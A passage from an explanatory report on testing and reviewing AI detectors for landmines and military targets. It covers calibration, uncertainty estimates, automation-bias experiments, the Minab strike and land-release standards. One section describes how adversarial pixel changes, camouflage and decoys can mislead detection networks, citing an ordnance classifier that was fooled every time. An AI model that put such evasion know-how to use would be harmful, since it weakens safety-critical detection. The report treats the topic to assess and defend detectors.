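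A realistic test is also easily disrupted. Yvinec describes a balanced schedule of operators, detectors and lanes in which losing one run could force analysts to discard 17 others, more than a fifth of the data. Drone trials in wartime Ukraine lose whole days to wind and flight bans, so organisers there need spare days or a simpler design.

### Blind scoring and fixed rules

Yvinec's team ran a double-blind test of the ADE 651, a fake detector with a swivelling antenna. Its British seller claimed it could detect explosives and drugs from a distance, and Iraqi forces used it at checkpoints to search for car bombs. One person prepared 66 samples, choosing at random between cannabis and paper. Another, who did not know what they contained, took them to the operator. The operator reported drugs in 10 of the 26 samples with cannabis (38%) and in 14 of the 40 with paper (35%). The likelihood ratio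 is 1.1, so an alarm was almost no evidence that a sample contained cannabis. In 2013, a British court sentenced the seller to ten years in prison for fraud.

The people working with a detector can pick up hints from an examiner's face, even though the program can't. A pilot who knows where the mines are may fly lower over them, and an analyst may discard a blurred image that would have counted as a miss. The people who score the results should not know which team produced them.

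The team also has to fix its threshold before it learns where the mines are. Otherwise it can choose a threshold just low enough to include the hardest mine. Trying many detectors and reporting only the best also inflates the result. If 20 detectors each miss 10% of mines, and their misses are unrelated, there is a 70% chance that at least one of them finds all 27 mines. The best detector therefore needs a new test on other mines.

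Testers also need to decide in advance how close an alarm must be to a mine to count as a hit. CEN draws a circle round each target that extends 10 centimetres beyond its metal parts. In a 2009 trial that Yvinec observed, the share of targets with a hit ranged from 50% to 90%, depending on the soil. When analysts doubled the size of the circles, the share rose above 90% for most detectors. The operators may have found the mines but marked them inaccurately, or the larger circles may have included stray marks by chance.

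Drone tests need larger circles around each mine because a slight tilt of the camera can shift a detection by more than a metre. But with a radius of two metres, a program that scattered 500 alarms at random over each hectare would appear to find 47% of the mines, because that share of the circles would contain at least one alarm by chance.

The purpose of a test affects its score too. Yvinec recalls that a report on metal detectors surprised deminers in 2007 because most of the devices scored well below 100%. The organisers wanted to compare the devices, so they buried targets near the limit of what the devices could detect. The scores were useful for choosing a detector but not for predicting how many mines it would miss in ordinary work.

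### How software can signal doubt

Even a good test gives only an average, and a survey team also needs to know which results to distrust. The simplest signal is the detector's score, provided that it is calibrated, meaning that about 80% of detections with a score near 0.8 are real. Developers check this by grouping detections with similar scores and counting how many are correct. One common correction, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw output z by a constant T before converting it to a score:

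score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T))

A raw output of 3 gives a score of 0.95 if T is 1 and 0.82 if T is 2. Developers choose the T that best fits a set of labelled images. Adjusting T doesn't change the order of the detections, so a mine that scored lower than a stone will still score lower.

Calibration also depends on how common mines are. Suppose developers calibrated a detector on a set of candidates, half of them mines, and it gives a new candidate a score of 0.8. In a field where one candidate in 100 is a mine, the probability that this candidate is a mine is only about 4%, by Bayes' rule.

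Monte Carlo dropout measures how much a result depends on particular parts of the network. The program analyses the same image repeatedly and switches off a different random selection of the network's units each time. The average of the N scores is the prediction, and their variance is a measure of uncertainty:

variance = (1/N) × sum of (each score − average score)²

For example, five passes with scores of 0.9, 0.2, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.8 have an average of 0.6 and a variance of 0.084. Five scores of 0.6 have the same average but a variance of zero, so the score doesn't depend on which units are switched off.

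The method also works with object detectors. *Assessing the Uncertainty and Robustness of the Laptop Refurbishing Software* (2024) describes adding it to programs that look for stickers on laptops, with 20 passes for each image. The best detector on SULAND's American images processes 22 images a second, so it can search the 77 tiles of one large photograph in 3.5 seconds. Running the whole network 20 times on each tile would increase that to 70 seconds.

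A different check detects images unlike those used in training. A network converts each image into a long list of numbers before classifying it, and a program can measure how far this list is from the lists for the training images. Snow or an unusual soil may produce a large distance, which is a sign to the team that the detector's test scores may not apply.

Any of these signals can trigger abstention, in which the software reports neither "mine" nor "no mine" and leaves the decision to someone else. In an invented example, software searches 10,000 tiles and misses 20 mines. It then abstains on the 1,500 most doubtful tiles. If those tiles contain 15 of the missed mines, people can find them by checking 15% of the ground. If the doubt signal is no better than chance, they would contain only about three.

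A test should report how often the software abstains as well as how often it is wrong, since software that always abstains never makes an error. The survey team also has to record the tiles on which the software abstains as unsearched, not empty.

### Uncertainty in simulated ordnance images

*Uncertainty Quantification In Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout* (Lekhak, Ientilucci and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of Monte Carlo dropout for classifying explosive ordnance in images. The researchers adapted ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, to distinguish grenades, land mines, projectiles and rockets. All 5,952 images were simulated, with 5,208 used for training, 496 for validation and 248 for testing. The program made 100 passes over each test image with a dropout rate of 10%.

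The network classified every unaltered test image correctly. The researchers then changed the pixels of one grenade image in ways designed to mislead the network but hard for a person to see. They used two techniques at several strengths, and the network was wrong every time.

| Image | Network's answer | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Grenade, unaltered | Grenade (correct) | 0.222 |
| Same image, first technique, three strengths | Projectile (wrong) | 0.278, 0.434 and 0.555 |
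| Same image, second technique, two strengths | Land mine (wrong) | 2.454 and 5.614 |
| A noisy image from the training set | Correct class | 0.839 |

Lekhak and colleagues conclude that uncertainty can help to flag unreliable predictions. This is clear for the second technique, where uncertainty rose at least elevenfold. But the weakest alteration led to a wrong answer with an uncertainty of 0.278, barely above the 0.222 of the correct answer. Even in this table, no single cut-off would separate right answers from wrong ones, because the correct answer for the noisy image was more uncertain than three of the wrong answers.

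The evidence is also limited. The results for altered images all come from one picture, and the test images belong to the same simulated set as the training images. The researchers call the work a proof of concept and say that cut-offs would have to come from real data. The uncertainty values have no obvious scale either. They include values above 0.25, the maximum variance for scores between 0 and 1, so they apparently describe the network's raw outputs.

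### Why a network can be confidently wrong

A classifier like this one normally ends by converting its raw outputs, z, into scores that add up to 1:

score for class i = e^(zᵢ) / sum of e^(zⱼ) over all classes

If a detector has only four classes, all of them munitions, its scores for those classes must add up to 100% even when the picture shows a stone. If its raw outputs for the stone are 6 for land mine, 1 for grenade, 1 for projectile and 0 for rocket, the score for land mine is 98%. That score means only that the stone resembles a land mine much more than it resembles the other three.

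Training tends to make the scores more extreme. The usual procedure penalises the network for any score below 1 on the correct class, so the network keeps widening the gaps between its raw outputs even after its answers are right. It then produces similarly large gaps for unfamiliar objects that share a few features with the training examples.

Monte Carlo dropout may not reveal such an error. Lekhak and colleagues placed their dropout just before the final layer, so all 100 passes start from the same features. If the earlier layers produce mine-like features for a stone, most passes will classify the stone as a mine.

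Misses are a harder problem for object detectors, because a detector that draws no box round a mine in any pass has no prediction whose uncertainty it could report. A check for unfamiliar images might still flag the whole scene, but not if the mine has an unusual colour and lies on familiar gravel.

### Deception as part of the test

People who lay mines or build car bombs may try to mislead the software. They can camouflage a threat to resemble its background, set out harmless decoys that resemble threats, or use adversarial patterns, which are markings designed to make a neural network produce a wrong result.

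No published study appears to have measured outdoors how well deliberate deception works against a drone's mine detector. The nearest evidence on camouflage comes from accidental cover on the Oklahoma test field, where a year of dirt and plant growth left some visible objects unidentifiable even to experts who knew where they were. Someone trying to hide the objects could presumably do better. Maven also had difficulty with tanks that had lost their turrets, which suggests that changing a familiar outline can be enough to prevent recognition.

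The effect of decoys depends on their number. In the invented 25-hectare field with 75 mines, the software raised about 250 false alarms, and 21% of its alarms were real. If someone adds 300 decoys and the software reports 80% of them, the share of real alarms falls to 12%. The software still finds the same number of mines, but deminers have 240 more places to investigate.

The grenade result shows that a very small adversarial change to an image can be enough to cause an error on a computer, but this may not carry over to a field. Researchers control every pixel in a digital image, while outdoors the light, the camera angle and the dirt on an object keep changing. From a drone, a PMN mine may fill fewer than 100 pixels, and the camera blurs away any marking much finer than a pixel. Whoever makes the pattern may also not know which detector the drone uses.

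However, these obstacles do not rule out an effect. Lekhak and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which stickers on traffic signs and patterns on clothing caused networks to make recognition errors in the real world. None involved small objects photographed from a drone, so measuring the effect for mines would require outdoor flights with the actual camera. Such patterns would matter little for an ordinary car bomb, which already looks like a harmless car.

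Deception also undermines the sample-size calculation, which assumes that future mines will resemble a random selection of those in the test. An opponent who learns that the detector misses mines under one kind of cover will keep using that cover. A detector that missed none of 750 ordinary mines could then miss nearly all the new ones. Testers should therefore ask a separate team to try to defeat the detector, and report those results without averaging them with the rest. A legal review of a weapon that uses the software would need the same evidence.

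### Finding misses after deployment

Once a detector is in use, deminers can record a false alarm when they dig and find no mine. But no one has a reason to dig where the detector flagged nothing, so a missed mine may stay unrecorded until it injures someone.

Checking a random sample of the unmarked ground is slow. In the 25-hectare example, the software missed seven or eight mines among almost 250,000 unmarked square metres. One deminer, covering 25 square metres a day, would need 40 days to search 1,000 of those square metres and would have about a 3% chance of finding a mine.

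A check on the detector has to be able to find what the software missed. The Geneva International Centre for Humanitarian Demining cites a rule in the International Mine Action Standards that any inspection method "must be capable of indicating any potential target", so inspectors may use a different method from the one used for clearance. A second flight with the same camera would probably miss the same buried mines.

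Deminers can estimate a drone's recall, the share of mines it detects, by searching the same ground by other means. If a ground team finds 50 mines and the drone had reported 40 of them, the drone's recall is about 80%. The true figure is lower if both miss some mines, such as deeply buried plastic ones.

Organisers can also place inert mines in survey areas without telling the drone team. Placing five in each of 150 survey areas would give 750 trials on 150 pieces of ground. Organisers can lay these mines only where it is safe to walk, such as along the edges and in cleared lanes, so the results may not apply to the overgrown middle of a field.

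A team that monitors only false alarms can be falsely reassured, because recall can fall sharply while precision hardly changes, as happened in the Binghamton tests with replica butterfly mines. The team would learn more by also recording how many images the software marks as unfamiliar, and by repeating the test when the season, camera or software changes, since results for one version of the software may not apply to the next.

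When armed forces use software to help choose vehicles to attack, false alarms can be harder to record than misses. A missed car bomb usually explodes, but a mistaken strike can destroy the evidence that the car was harmless. To count mistaken strikes, the force would have to examine the wrecks and interview survivors and relatives, even after strikes it believes were correct.

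## Does a person checking the output catch its mistakes?

People who review a detector's alarms can dismiss many of the false ones, but they cannot catch a mine that the software never flagged. They also accept some wrong labels. In one experiment on identifying aircraft, American military cadets followed wrong advice from an AI about 8% of the time, and civilians about 18%.

### Why reviewing alarms does not reduce misses

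Suppose the software has a recall of r, and a reviewer accepts a share a of its correct alarms. Together they find

final recall = r × a

Since a cannot be more than 1, the final recall cannot be higher than the software's own.

In the invented 25-hectare field with 75 mines, the software found about 68 and raised about 250 false alarms. Suppose a reviewer looks at the image behind each alarm and dismisses 90% of the false ones and 5% of the real ones. The false alarms fall to 25, which saves a great deal of digging, and the share of remaining alarms that are real rises from 21% to 72%. But the number of mines found falls to about 64, so the number missed rises from seven or eight to about 11.

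To reduce the misses, someone has to look where the software reported nothing. If the reviewer searches all the images and finds a share s of the mines that the software missed,

final recall = r × a + (1 − r) × s

In this field, the reviewer would have to find 45% of the missed mines just to make up for the real ones they wrongly dismissed. That may be difficult, because tall grass and other things that hid those mines from the software often hide them from people too. The reviewer would also have to look at every image, which the software was supposed to make unnecessary.

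People who know that software has already searched an image may search it less carefully. This is one form of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy warrants. Automation bias can lead to errors of omission, where someone does nothing because the machine raised no alarm, and errors of commission, where someone acts on the machine's wrong advice.

### Friend or enemy?

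*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; published in a journal in 2024) tested how readily people take an AI's advice. The participants were 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each classified ten partly hidden aircraft as friendly or hostile, with seven or ten seconds for each. After most answers, an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" suggested a classification, which was right or wrong at random, and the participant could switch answers. Participants switched 23% of the time.

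People with a little background in AI were the most likely to follow its advice. Horowitz and Kahn estimate that the chance of switching answers after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background, peaked at 25% for people with a little more, and fell to 16% for people with the most. They suggest that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about what AI can do.

Switching could be the right choice, because half of the advice was correct. The participants also did little better than chance, averaging 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds without a time limit, when guessing would give 2.5. Someone who is almost guessing has little to lose by taking advice, so these results may exaggerate how easily a trained analyst would switch.

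In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. The comparison uses only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

| | Civilians | Cadets |
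|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 1,592 | 516 |
| Switches to a wrong answer on AI advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The figures in the last row are about twice those in the row above because the AI's advice was wrong in only about half of the rounds. They are also adjusted for differences between the groups, including their practice scores. The cadets made only 20 such errors, so their true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 12%.

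Kahn and colleagues think that military education and training in AI may explain the cadets' better results, but they cannot prove it. The civilians came from nine countries and took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The cadets were also students in a classroom exercise, without the fatigue of an analyst finishing a night shift or the risk that a mistake would kill someone.

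The cadets switched nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing" as when they read that it was still in testing. The civilians switched at almost the same rate in both cases. The advice was equally accurate either way, so the cadets were responding to a claim they could not check. If a manufacturer overstates its test results, well-trained users may be the most affected.

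Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, and call this algorithm aversion, an unwarranted distrust of machines. The figure is probably a poor measure of distrust. The advice was correct in only about half of the rounds, so participants would have had to reject nine in ten correct suggestions to reach 45%. The count apparently includes everyone who kept an answer that already agreed with the AI.

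Crews have accepted incorrect output from automated systems and have also rejected correct output. In 2003, errors by the Patriot air-defence missile system's automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to an established practice of relying on the automated settings. In 1988, according to Kahn and colleagues, the combat system of the USS *Vincennes* correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the airliner down.

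### Too many alarms and too few targets

After many false alarms, people may start to ignore real ones, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues tested for this effect in a simulated search for sea mines, described in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (2021). Seventy adults, with an average age of 20, examined sonar images of the seabed. Half of the images contained an artificial mine. In some rounds, recognition software drew a box wherever it detected a mine.

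The software classified 83% of the images correctly at each of two settings. The cautious setting raised false alarms on 12% of the empty images and missed 22% of the mines, while the more sensitive setting raised false alarms on 24% and missed 10%. Participants were right 81% of the time with the cautious setting, 82% with the sensitive one, and 84% without the software once they had practised. Participants using the software were therefore no more accurate than either the software or people working alone. By a stricter measure of how well people distinguish mines from clutter, participants did significantly worse with the sensitive setting than without help.

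Participants did not start ignoring the software because of its false alarms (the cry-wolf effect). Those who did not know its false-alarm rate reported mines more readily when the software did, so they were following it. Those who knew the rate were more consistent in how readily they reported mines and trusted the software more, but they were no more accurate.

This was a mild test of the effect, because most of the alarms were real. Even at the sensitive setting, the software flagged 45 mines for every 12 false alarms, a precision of 79%. In the demining programmes in Cambodia, Sri Lanka and Kosovo, only about 3% of signals were mines even after the radar check. Knocton and colleagues cite earlier research in which people responded to fewer alarms as precision fell. An analyst who sees 30 false alarms for every mine therefore has much more reason to stop paying attention.

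Rare targets are also easy to overlook. When people seldom find anything, they tend to stop searching each image sooner, and they have little reason to slow down because nearly every quick verdict of "nothing here" is correct. Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, note that naval analysts often go through a whole set of sonar images without finding a threat. They also describe a tendency to stop searching after finding one target. A box drawn by software could also lead people to stop searching too soon, which is dangerous in a minefield because mines are often close together.

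The best evidence on trained staff comes from Smith and colleagues' own experiment. They analysed results from 36 active-duty military personnel with formal training in finding threats on the seabed. The participants stayed awake for more than 24 hours and searched sonar images in four sessions. They worked without software in one session, while alert, and with it in the other three, as they grew more tired. The software's performance did not change between sessions, and it raised some false alarms and missed some targets.

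The participants' accuracy did not fall when they were tired, but their confidence became a worse guide to whether they were right, and they trusted the software less. On the job, analysts have to rate their confidence in each detection, and commanders use the rating to decide what to send to investigate or destroy the object. A tired analyst could therefore find as many mines as before but mislead the commander with a poor confidence rating. The experiment does not show that the software protected the participants' accuracy, because no one searched without it while tired.

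### What a person can add

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) argues from experience that people should keep the decision to kill. In August 2009, Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers through a 27-hour firefight in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan. Radio intercepts suggested that enemy fighters were approaching. Snipers with powerful scopes reported movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, but they fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

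Ramos thinks software might have prevented this by combining the sensor feeds and flagging contradictions, but wants it only to inform the decision. A child crouching beside a road might be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. Soldiers use context, behaviour and social cues to tell which, and Ramos believes more data and computing power will not give software this kind of judgement.

The story supports Ramos's first point better than the second. An experienced leader with several sources of information made a serious mistake. But because all the sources agreed, software might have found no contradiction to flag, and the story doesn't show that software would have judged better.

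A stronger reason to involve people is that they can find out what the image doesn't show. A local colleague may recognise a compound as a charity's office, and a farmer may know which field the soldiers mined. People can also decide to wait until a car has left a crowded street or the grass has died back.

Waiting for a person to check the output does little harm in a humanitarian survey but can get people killed at a checkpoint. The van at Barisha was about 27 seconds from American troops, so if it had carried a bomb, a check that took a minute would have come too late. An analyst can also make things worse by overruling a correct alarm because the picture looks harmless. The crew of the *Vincennes* also overruled a correct identification.

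### Old data and fast approvals at Minab

Speed can also mean that a human check remains but has little effect. Witnesses told a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control of AI-enabled decisions, Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. Defense One (2026) reports that US policy requires people to select all targets, but that the head of US Central Command has said AI helps planners do hours or days of work in seconds. If planning speeds up that much and checking does not, checking takes up most of the remaining time, and people face more pressure to cut it short.

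An American missile strike on 28 February 2026 hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran. At least 157 people died, most of them children (Airwars, 2026). The school building had once stood inside a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. A wall had separated the two by 2016, but US intelligence databases still listed the site as military (Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*).

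The Pentagon has not published its investigation. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) says officials familiar with the investigation told Bloomberg that the causes included outdated intelligence, a wrong classification, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, but AI's exact role was still unresolved in late October. The sources for Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people. These accounts can all be true, since software may recommend a site because people left a wrong entry in its database.

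Reviewers who saw only the old record would have had little reason to doubt the target, Semafor points out, so even a careful person could have approved it. However, some analysts had noticed signs of civilian use in satellite images, such as separate entrances and a playground. According to Chennamkulath, nobody added this to the main targeting database. *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026) says three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence. If these accounts are right, people did catch the mistake, but what they knew did not affect the decision.

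Some targeting experts now propose automated checks against public sources such as Google Maps, which would flag anomalies for a person to review, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. This could help because the public map would not depend on the military's old record.

### Designing a better check

The experiments support some ways of improving a human check more than others.

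| Design | Problem it addresses | Support in these experiments and cases |
|---|---|---|
| Tell reviewers the false-alarm rate | Reviewers drift with the software's setting | Tested, with steadier judgements but no gain in accuracy |
| Have reviewers judge before they see the label | Reviewers accept wrong labels | Indirect |
| Show raw images and rival explanations | Reviewers accept wrong labels | Indirect, from a review of other research |
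| Add a second reviewer who has not heard the first one's view | Reviewers share assumptions | Calculation only |
| Sample areas reported empty | The software misses threats | Calculation only |
| Set a minimum review time | Reviewers approve in haste | Untested |
| Let reviewers stop the process | Others ignore reviewers' doubts | Reports about Minab, but no experiment |

Everyone in the aircraft experiments gave an answer before seeing the advice, and wrong advice still changed some of their minds. Since nobody saw the advice first, these experiments do not show how much answering first helped. There is some evidence that the way a computer's marks are presented matters. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes experiments in which people searching medical images relied too heavily on such marks. They missed fewer cancers, with no more false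 alarms, when the marks appeared in a "confirm" mode than when they appeared automatically. The miss rate was 21% in the "confirm" mode, compared with 32% in an "interactive" mode in a separate experiment. In mine detection, a reviewer who searches the image before any boxes appear may also find a mine that the software missed.

In a 2025 review cited by Kahn and colleagues, Romeo and Conti favour designs that make people engage critically with a machine's output and verify it independently. Explanations of that output that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. For a suspected car bomb, the display could show the unmarked video and prompt the reviewer to write down the most likely innocent explanation before approving anything. This would target the confirmation bias that contributed to the Kabul strike.

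Like a second sensor, a second reviewer helps most when independent of the first. If each accepts 20% of wrong labels, two independent reviewers will both accept only 4%, but the rate stays at 20% if the second defers to the first. It will also stay high if both work from the same outdated record. Requiring both reviewers to agree makes sense for an attack, but in a mine survey either reviewer's suspicion should be enough to mark a spot.

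**Sampling empty areas.** In the 25-hectare field, a reviewer might examine 10,000 of the one-metre tiles that the software reported as empty, or about 4% of the field. At two seconds each, this would take five and a half hours. The sample would have only about a 26% chance of including any of the seven or eight missed mines. If the software's recall had fallen to 20%, it would have missed 60 mines, and the chance would be 91%. Sampling is therefore likely to reveal that a detector has failed, provided the mines are visible, but unlikely to find the last few mines. The reviewer should start with tiles on which the software abstained. The organisers could also insert artificial mines into some images, as Knocton and colleagues did, to measure how many the reviewer misses.

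If each targeting decision had to take at least five minutes, 20 people could make only 240 an hour. The US Army would need 84 people to reach the 1,000 an hour its leaders hope for. Time alone did not prevent the mistake in Kabul, where the team watched the car for eight hours. At Minab, requiring a recent image of the site would probably have helped more than five extra minutes with the old record.

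**Authority to stop.** A reviewer's doubts are of little use if others can ignore them, as officials reportedly did with the warnings before Minab. One remedy is to let any reviewer halt an attack until someone answers a specific objection, such as the age of the intelligence. This would cause delays, and some of the halted attacks would have been on real threats. Armed forces could measure both effects in exercises that mix simulated car bombs with harmless cars that have suspicious histories. They would record which attacks reviewers stop and how long crews take to resolve each objection.

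## When may ground be treated as clear on a drone's evidence?

Drone photographs cannot show that a field is safe, although a photograph of a mine can confirm that it is dangerous. Settled soil with plastic mines underneath looks the same on camera as clean soil. Deminers therefore use drone images as one kind of evidence in land release, the process by which they survey suspected land, clear it where necessary and declare it safe to use.

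### From suspicion to handover

In each affected country, a national mine action authority sets the criteria for releasing land, usually by adapting the International Mine Action Standards (IMAS). The process has five stages:

| Stage | What people do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Non-technical survey | Interview residents and former soldiers, and study records and images, without entering the suspected area | They record land as hazardous or "cancel" it |
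| Technical survey | Examine the ground with detectors, machines or dogs | They "reduce" the hazardous area |
| Clearance | Remove or destroy all explosive ordnance down to a set depth | The land counts as cleared |
| Quality control | Inspect the land and the reports | They accept the work or send it back |
| Handover | Give the land and its records to the authorities or the community | People use the land |

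UNMAS's *Land Release* (2009), as amended in 2019, calls a hazardous area "suspected" if the evidence is indirect, such as a villager's report or fertile land that nobody farms, and "confirmed" if the evidence is direct, such as a visible mine or an accident at a known spot. Fear alone does not count as evidence. Teams may skip stages or change their order, but they need the same confidence that the land is free of explosives whether they cancel, reduce or clear it. A drone survey therefore has to meet the same standard as a deminer's search with a detector.

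A major revision of this standard, IMAS 07.11, took effect in January 2026. UNMAS's *One Humanity* (2026), a summary of that April's meeting of mine action directors, reports that the new edition explicitly recognises that remote sensing can serve as technical survey if it has been properly trialled. Angela De Santis of the Swiss demining foundation FSD, who sits on the standard's technical working group, said the biggest change is that authorities now release land because the evidence meets national criteria, whichever activity produced it.

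The revision gives drones a formal role but does not settle how far anyone may rely on them. Rabie al Jawashi, whose organisation first tried drones in Libya in 2016, told the meeting that operators still lack guidance on accreditation, minimum training and whether a drone survey can stand alone. Rabie and Basto add that authorities find it hard to approve these sensors without commonly accepted protocols for testing them. The metal detector is the only detection system with its own test protocol in the IMAS framework.

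### What an empty result proves

Land release depends on "all reasonable effort", which IMAS defines as a minimum acceptable level of effort. Deminers have reached it when further work would be unreasonable given the expected results. Each national authority decides what this means in practice.

The 2019 text sets a more precise test for land where nobody has found anything. The search must be one that "could reasonably have been expected to find evidence of contamination" if there was any. Finding nothing is therefore evidence that the ground is clear only if the method has high recall for the kinds of mine that might be there.

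Suppose, with invented numbers, that a field has a 70% chance of being free of mines, a 15% chance of holding ten plastic mines on the surface and a 15% chance of holding ten buried ones. A drone's camera and software detect 80% of surface mines and no buried ones. If the misses are unrelated, the chance of overlooking all ten surface mines is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million, so an empty result practically rules them out. But the result would be equally empty over buried mines and over clean soil. The probability of buried mines is now

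0.15 / (0.70 + 0.15) = 18%

The field still has almost a one in five chance of being mined, and a hundred more flights with the same camera would not lower that chance.

Radar would help a little. *A Comparative Evaluation of UAV-Based Remote Sensing and Geophysical Techniques* reports 18.2% recall for buried plastic items. At that rate, a drone's radar would miss all ten mines 13% of the time, and an empty radar survey would lower the risk to about 3%. If the field held two buried mines instead of ten, the risk would still be about 13%. Neither figure is low enough to send a farmer onto the land. Wet clay might make the radar miss every mine, and an empty result would then be almost no evidence that the ground is clear.

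To confirm a hazard, by contrast, the drone needs to find only one of the ten mines, though a person should check the image first.

### Who is liable for a missed mine?

The 2019 text puts the main responsibility for a mine left in released land on the state. Under its principles, the state accepts liability for victims, including those injured on land that a demining organisation has cancelled, reduced or cleared. By approving a land release policy and accepting the land, the government has in effect judged the remaining risk to be tolerably low. These principles are a model for national policy, so liability in any actual case depends on the country's own law.

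The organisation is normally not liable if an investigation finds that it followed the agreed policy. It is liable if the accident resulted from gross negligence or wilful misconduct, if it worked without accreditation, or if it deliberately broke national standards or departed grossly from the agreed procedure.

An organisation that cancelled land only because its software found nothing could therefore be liable if the national criteria required more. If the criteria allowed such a decision, the state that approved them would be responsible. The principles do not mention the makers of sensors or software, so an operator would need to settle the makers' liability in a contract.

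Gasser (2024), in *What Can Artificial Intelligence Offer Humanitarian Mine Action?*, objects that machine learning leaves no audit trail after a serious error, and so no sure way to prevent the error from happening again. This is only partly true of image detectors. If an organisation keeps its photographs, the software version, the threshold and the reviewers' decisions, investigators can run the same software on the same image and establish whether a missed mine was visible, whether its score fell below the threshold, or whether a reviewer dismissed it. They might still not learn why the network gave the mine a low score, and then they could not be sure that retraining had fixed the fault.

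### One field in four parts

In a hypothetical case, a villager reports mines in a 30-hectare field near a former front line, and surveyors record the whole field as a suspected hazardous area. A drone then photographs all of it.

| Part of the field | What the images show | Other evidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ploughed land, 12 hectares | Crop rows, no mines | Three years of farming without an accident | Cancel |
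| Strip beside a trench, 4 hectares | Three TM-62M mines in a row | A former soldier remembers laying mines there | Confirm and clear |
| Unused grassland, 10 hectares | No mines | None | Technical survey |
| Reeds by a stream, 4 hectares | Only plants | None | Record as unsearched, then technical survey |

The decisions follow example criteria in UNMAS's *All Reasonable Effort (ARE)* (2021), an advisory note that predates the new standard. National criteria may differ.

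In one of the note's examples, surveyors may cancel land that people have cultivated for three years to a depth of 10 centimetres, if at least two informants besides the owner confirm the cultivation. Images help here because they show farming, which would probably have set off a mine if one were there. The lack of visible mines adds little. One drone flight shows only this year's crop, so the surveyors would also want satellite images from earlier years.

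One visible mine is enough to confirm a hazardous area, but UNMAS cautions against drawing a large area around a single mine without further evidence. According to Rabie and Basto, a boundary that is too wide sends deminers onto safe ground, and one that is too narrow leaves mines outside it. In the strip beside the trench, a boundary drawn tightly around the three visible mines could leave out buried ones further along the row. The direction of the row, the line of the trench and the soldier's memory help the team place the boundary. Deminers then clear the whole strip, including the ground where the software found nothing.

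In the grassland and the reeds, the drone can only help to set priorities. The note suggests one of three methods for reducing such land: a mine detection dog that searches all of it, a tilling machine that covers all of it followed by a second clearance method, or manual clearance of at least a quarter of it.

Clearing a quarter of the ground may turn up no mines even when some are present. If ten mines lie at random, the chance that none is in the cleared quarter is 0.75¹⁰, or 6%. With three mines, it is 42%. The choice of which quarter to clear therefore matters, and the drone's images can improve it. Deminers could start next to the trench, along old vehicle tracks and at spots where the software's score fell just below the threshold.

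One deminer can search 25 square metres a day for low-metal mines, so clearing all 30 hectares would take 12,000 working days. Clearing only the strip and a quarter of the grassland and reeds would take 3,000, if the survey found no more mines. Just over half of the time saved comes from the ploughed land, where the farmer and the neighbours contributed at least as much evidence as the drone.

Software can also set priorities across a whole country. GICHD describes a Cambodian system that combines roads, waterways, elevation, population and past mine finds into a risk map showing where survey teams should go first. Its developers report over 90% agreement with real mine locations. That figure is hard to judge without also knowing how much land the map marks as risky, since a map that marked all of Cambodia would agree with every mine location.

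### AI-assisted imagery in Ukraine

Ukraine's national standard on land release covers the analysis of drone and satellite images in surveys, according to the Ministry of Defence (*State standardization now recognizes the use of UAV and satellite imagery*). The ministry's description does not mention AI.

The clearest official account of AI-assisted imagery, UNDP's *AI for demining* (2025), describes prototypes. In July 2025, about 50 people at a two-day event in Kyiv used roughly 30,000 images to train software to find explosive ordnance. The images came from field operations by the HALO Trust and UADamage, a Ukrainian company. UNDP said the models still needed testing and refinement before they could become part of a working tool.

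In its account, UNDP gives no measured savings in time or area and does not identify who would review the detections. Trained surveyors are probably best placed to review them, and their number is growing. According to GICHD's *MASG Meeting* (2026), the centre has taught 300 participants in survey or quality management since the full-scale invasion and certified 40 trainers. The national mine action database had about 40 users before 2022 and more than 1,000 by the end of 2025.

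Dmytro Panshyn of Ukraine's economy ministry told the April 2026 meeting about a scheme in which a farmer applies for demining, a state centre puts the work out to tender online, and inspectors certify the result. The reported cost savings of up to 70% apply to the scheme as a whole and do not measure how well image recognition works. Ukraine also drew up part of its 2026 demining plan with GRIT, an automated tool that ranks land by the expected benefits of releasing it but does not establish whether the land is safe.

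An operator could measure what AI-assisted images save by surveying similar fields with and without the software and recording the working days, the area released and any mines found later. Without the record of later finds, a team could appear efficient because it released land too easily.

### The cost of waiting and the cost of a mistake

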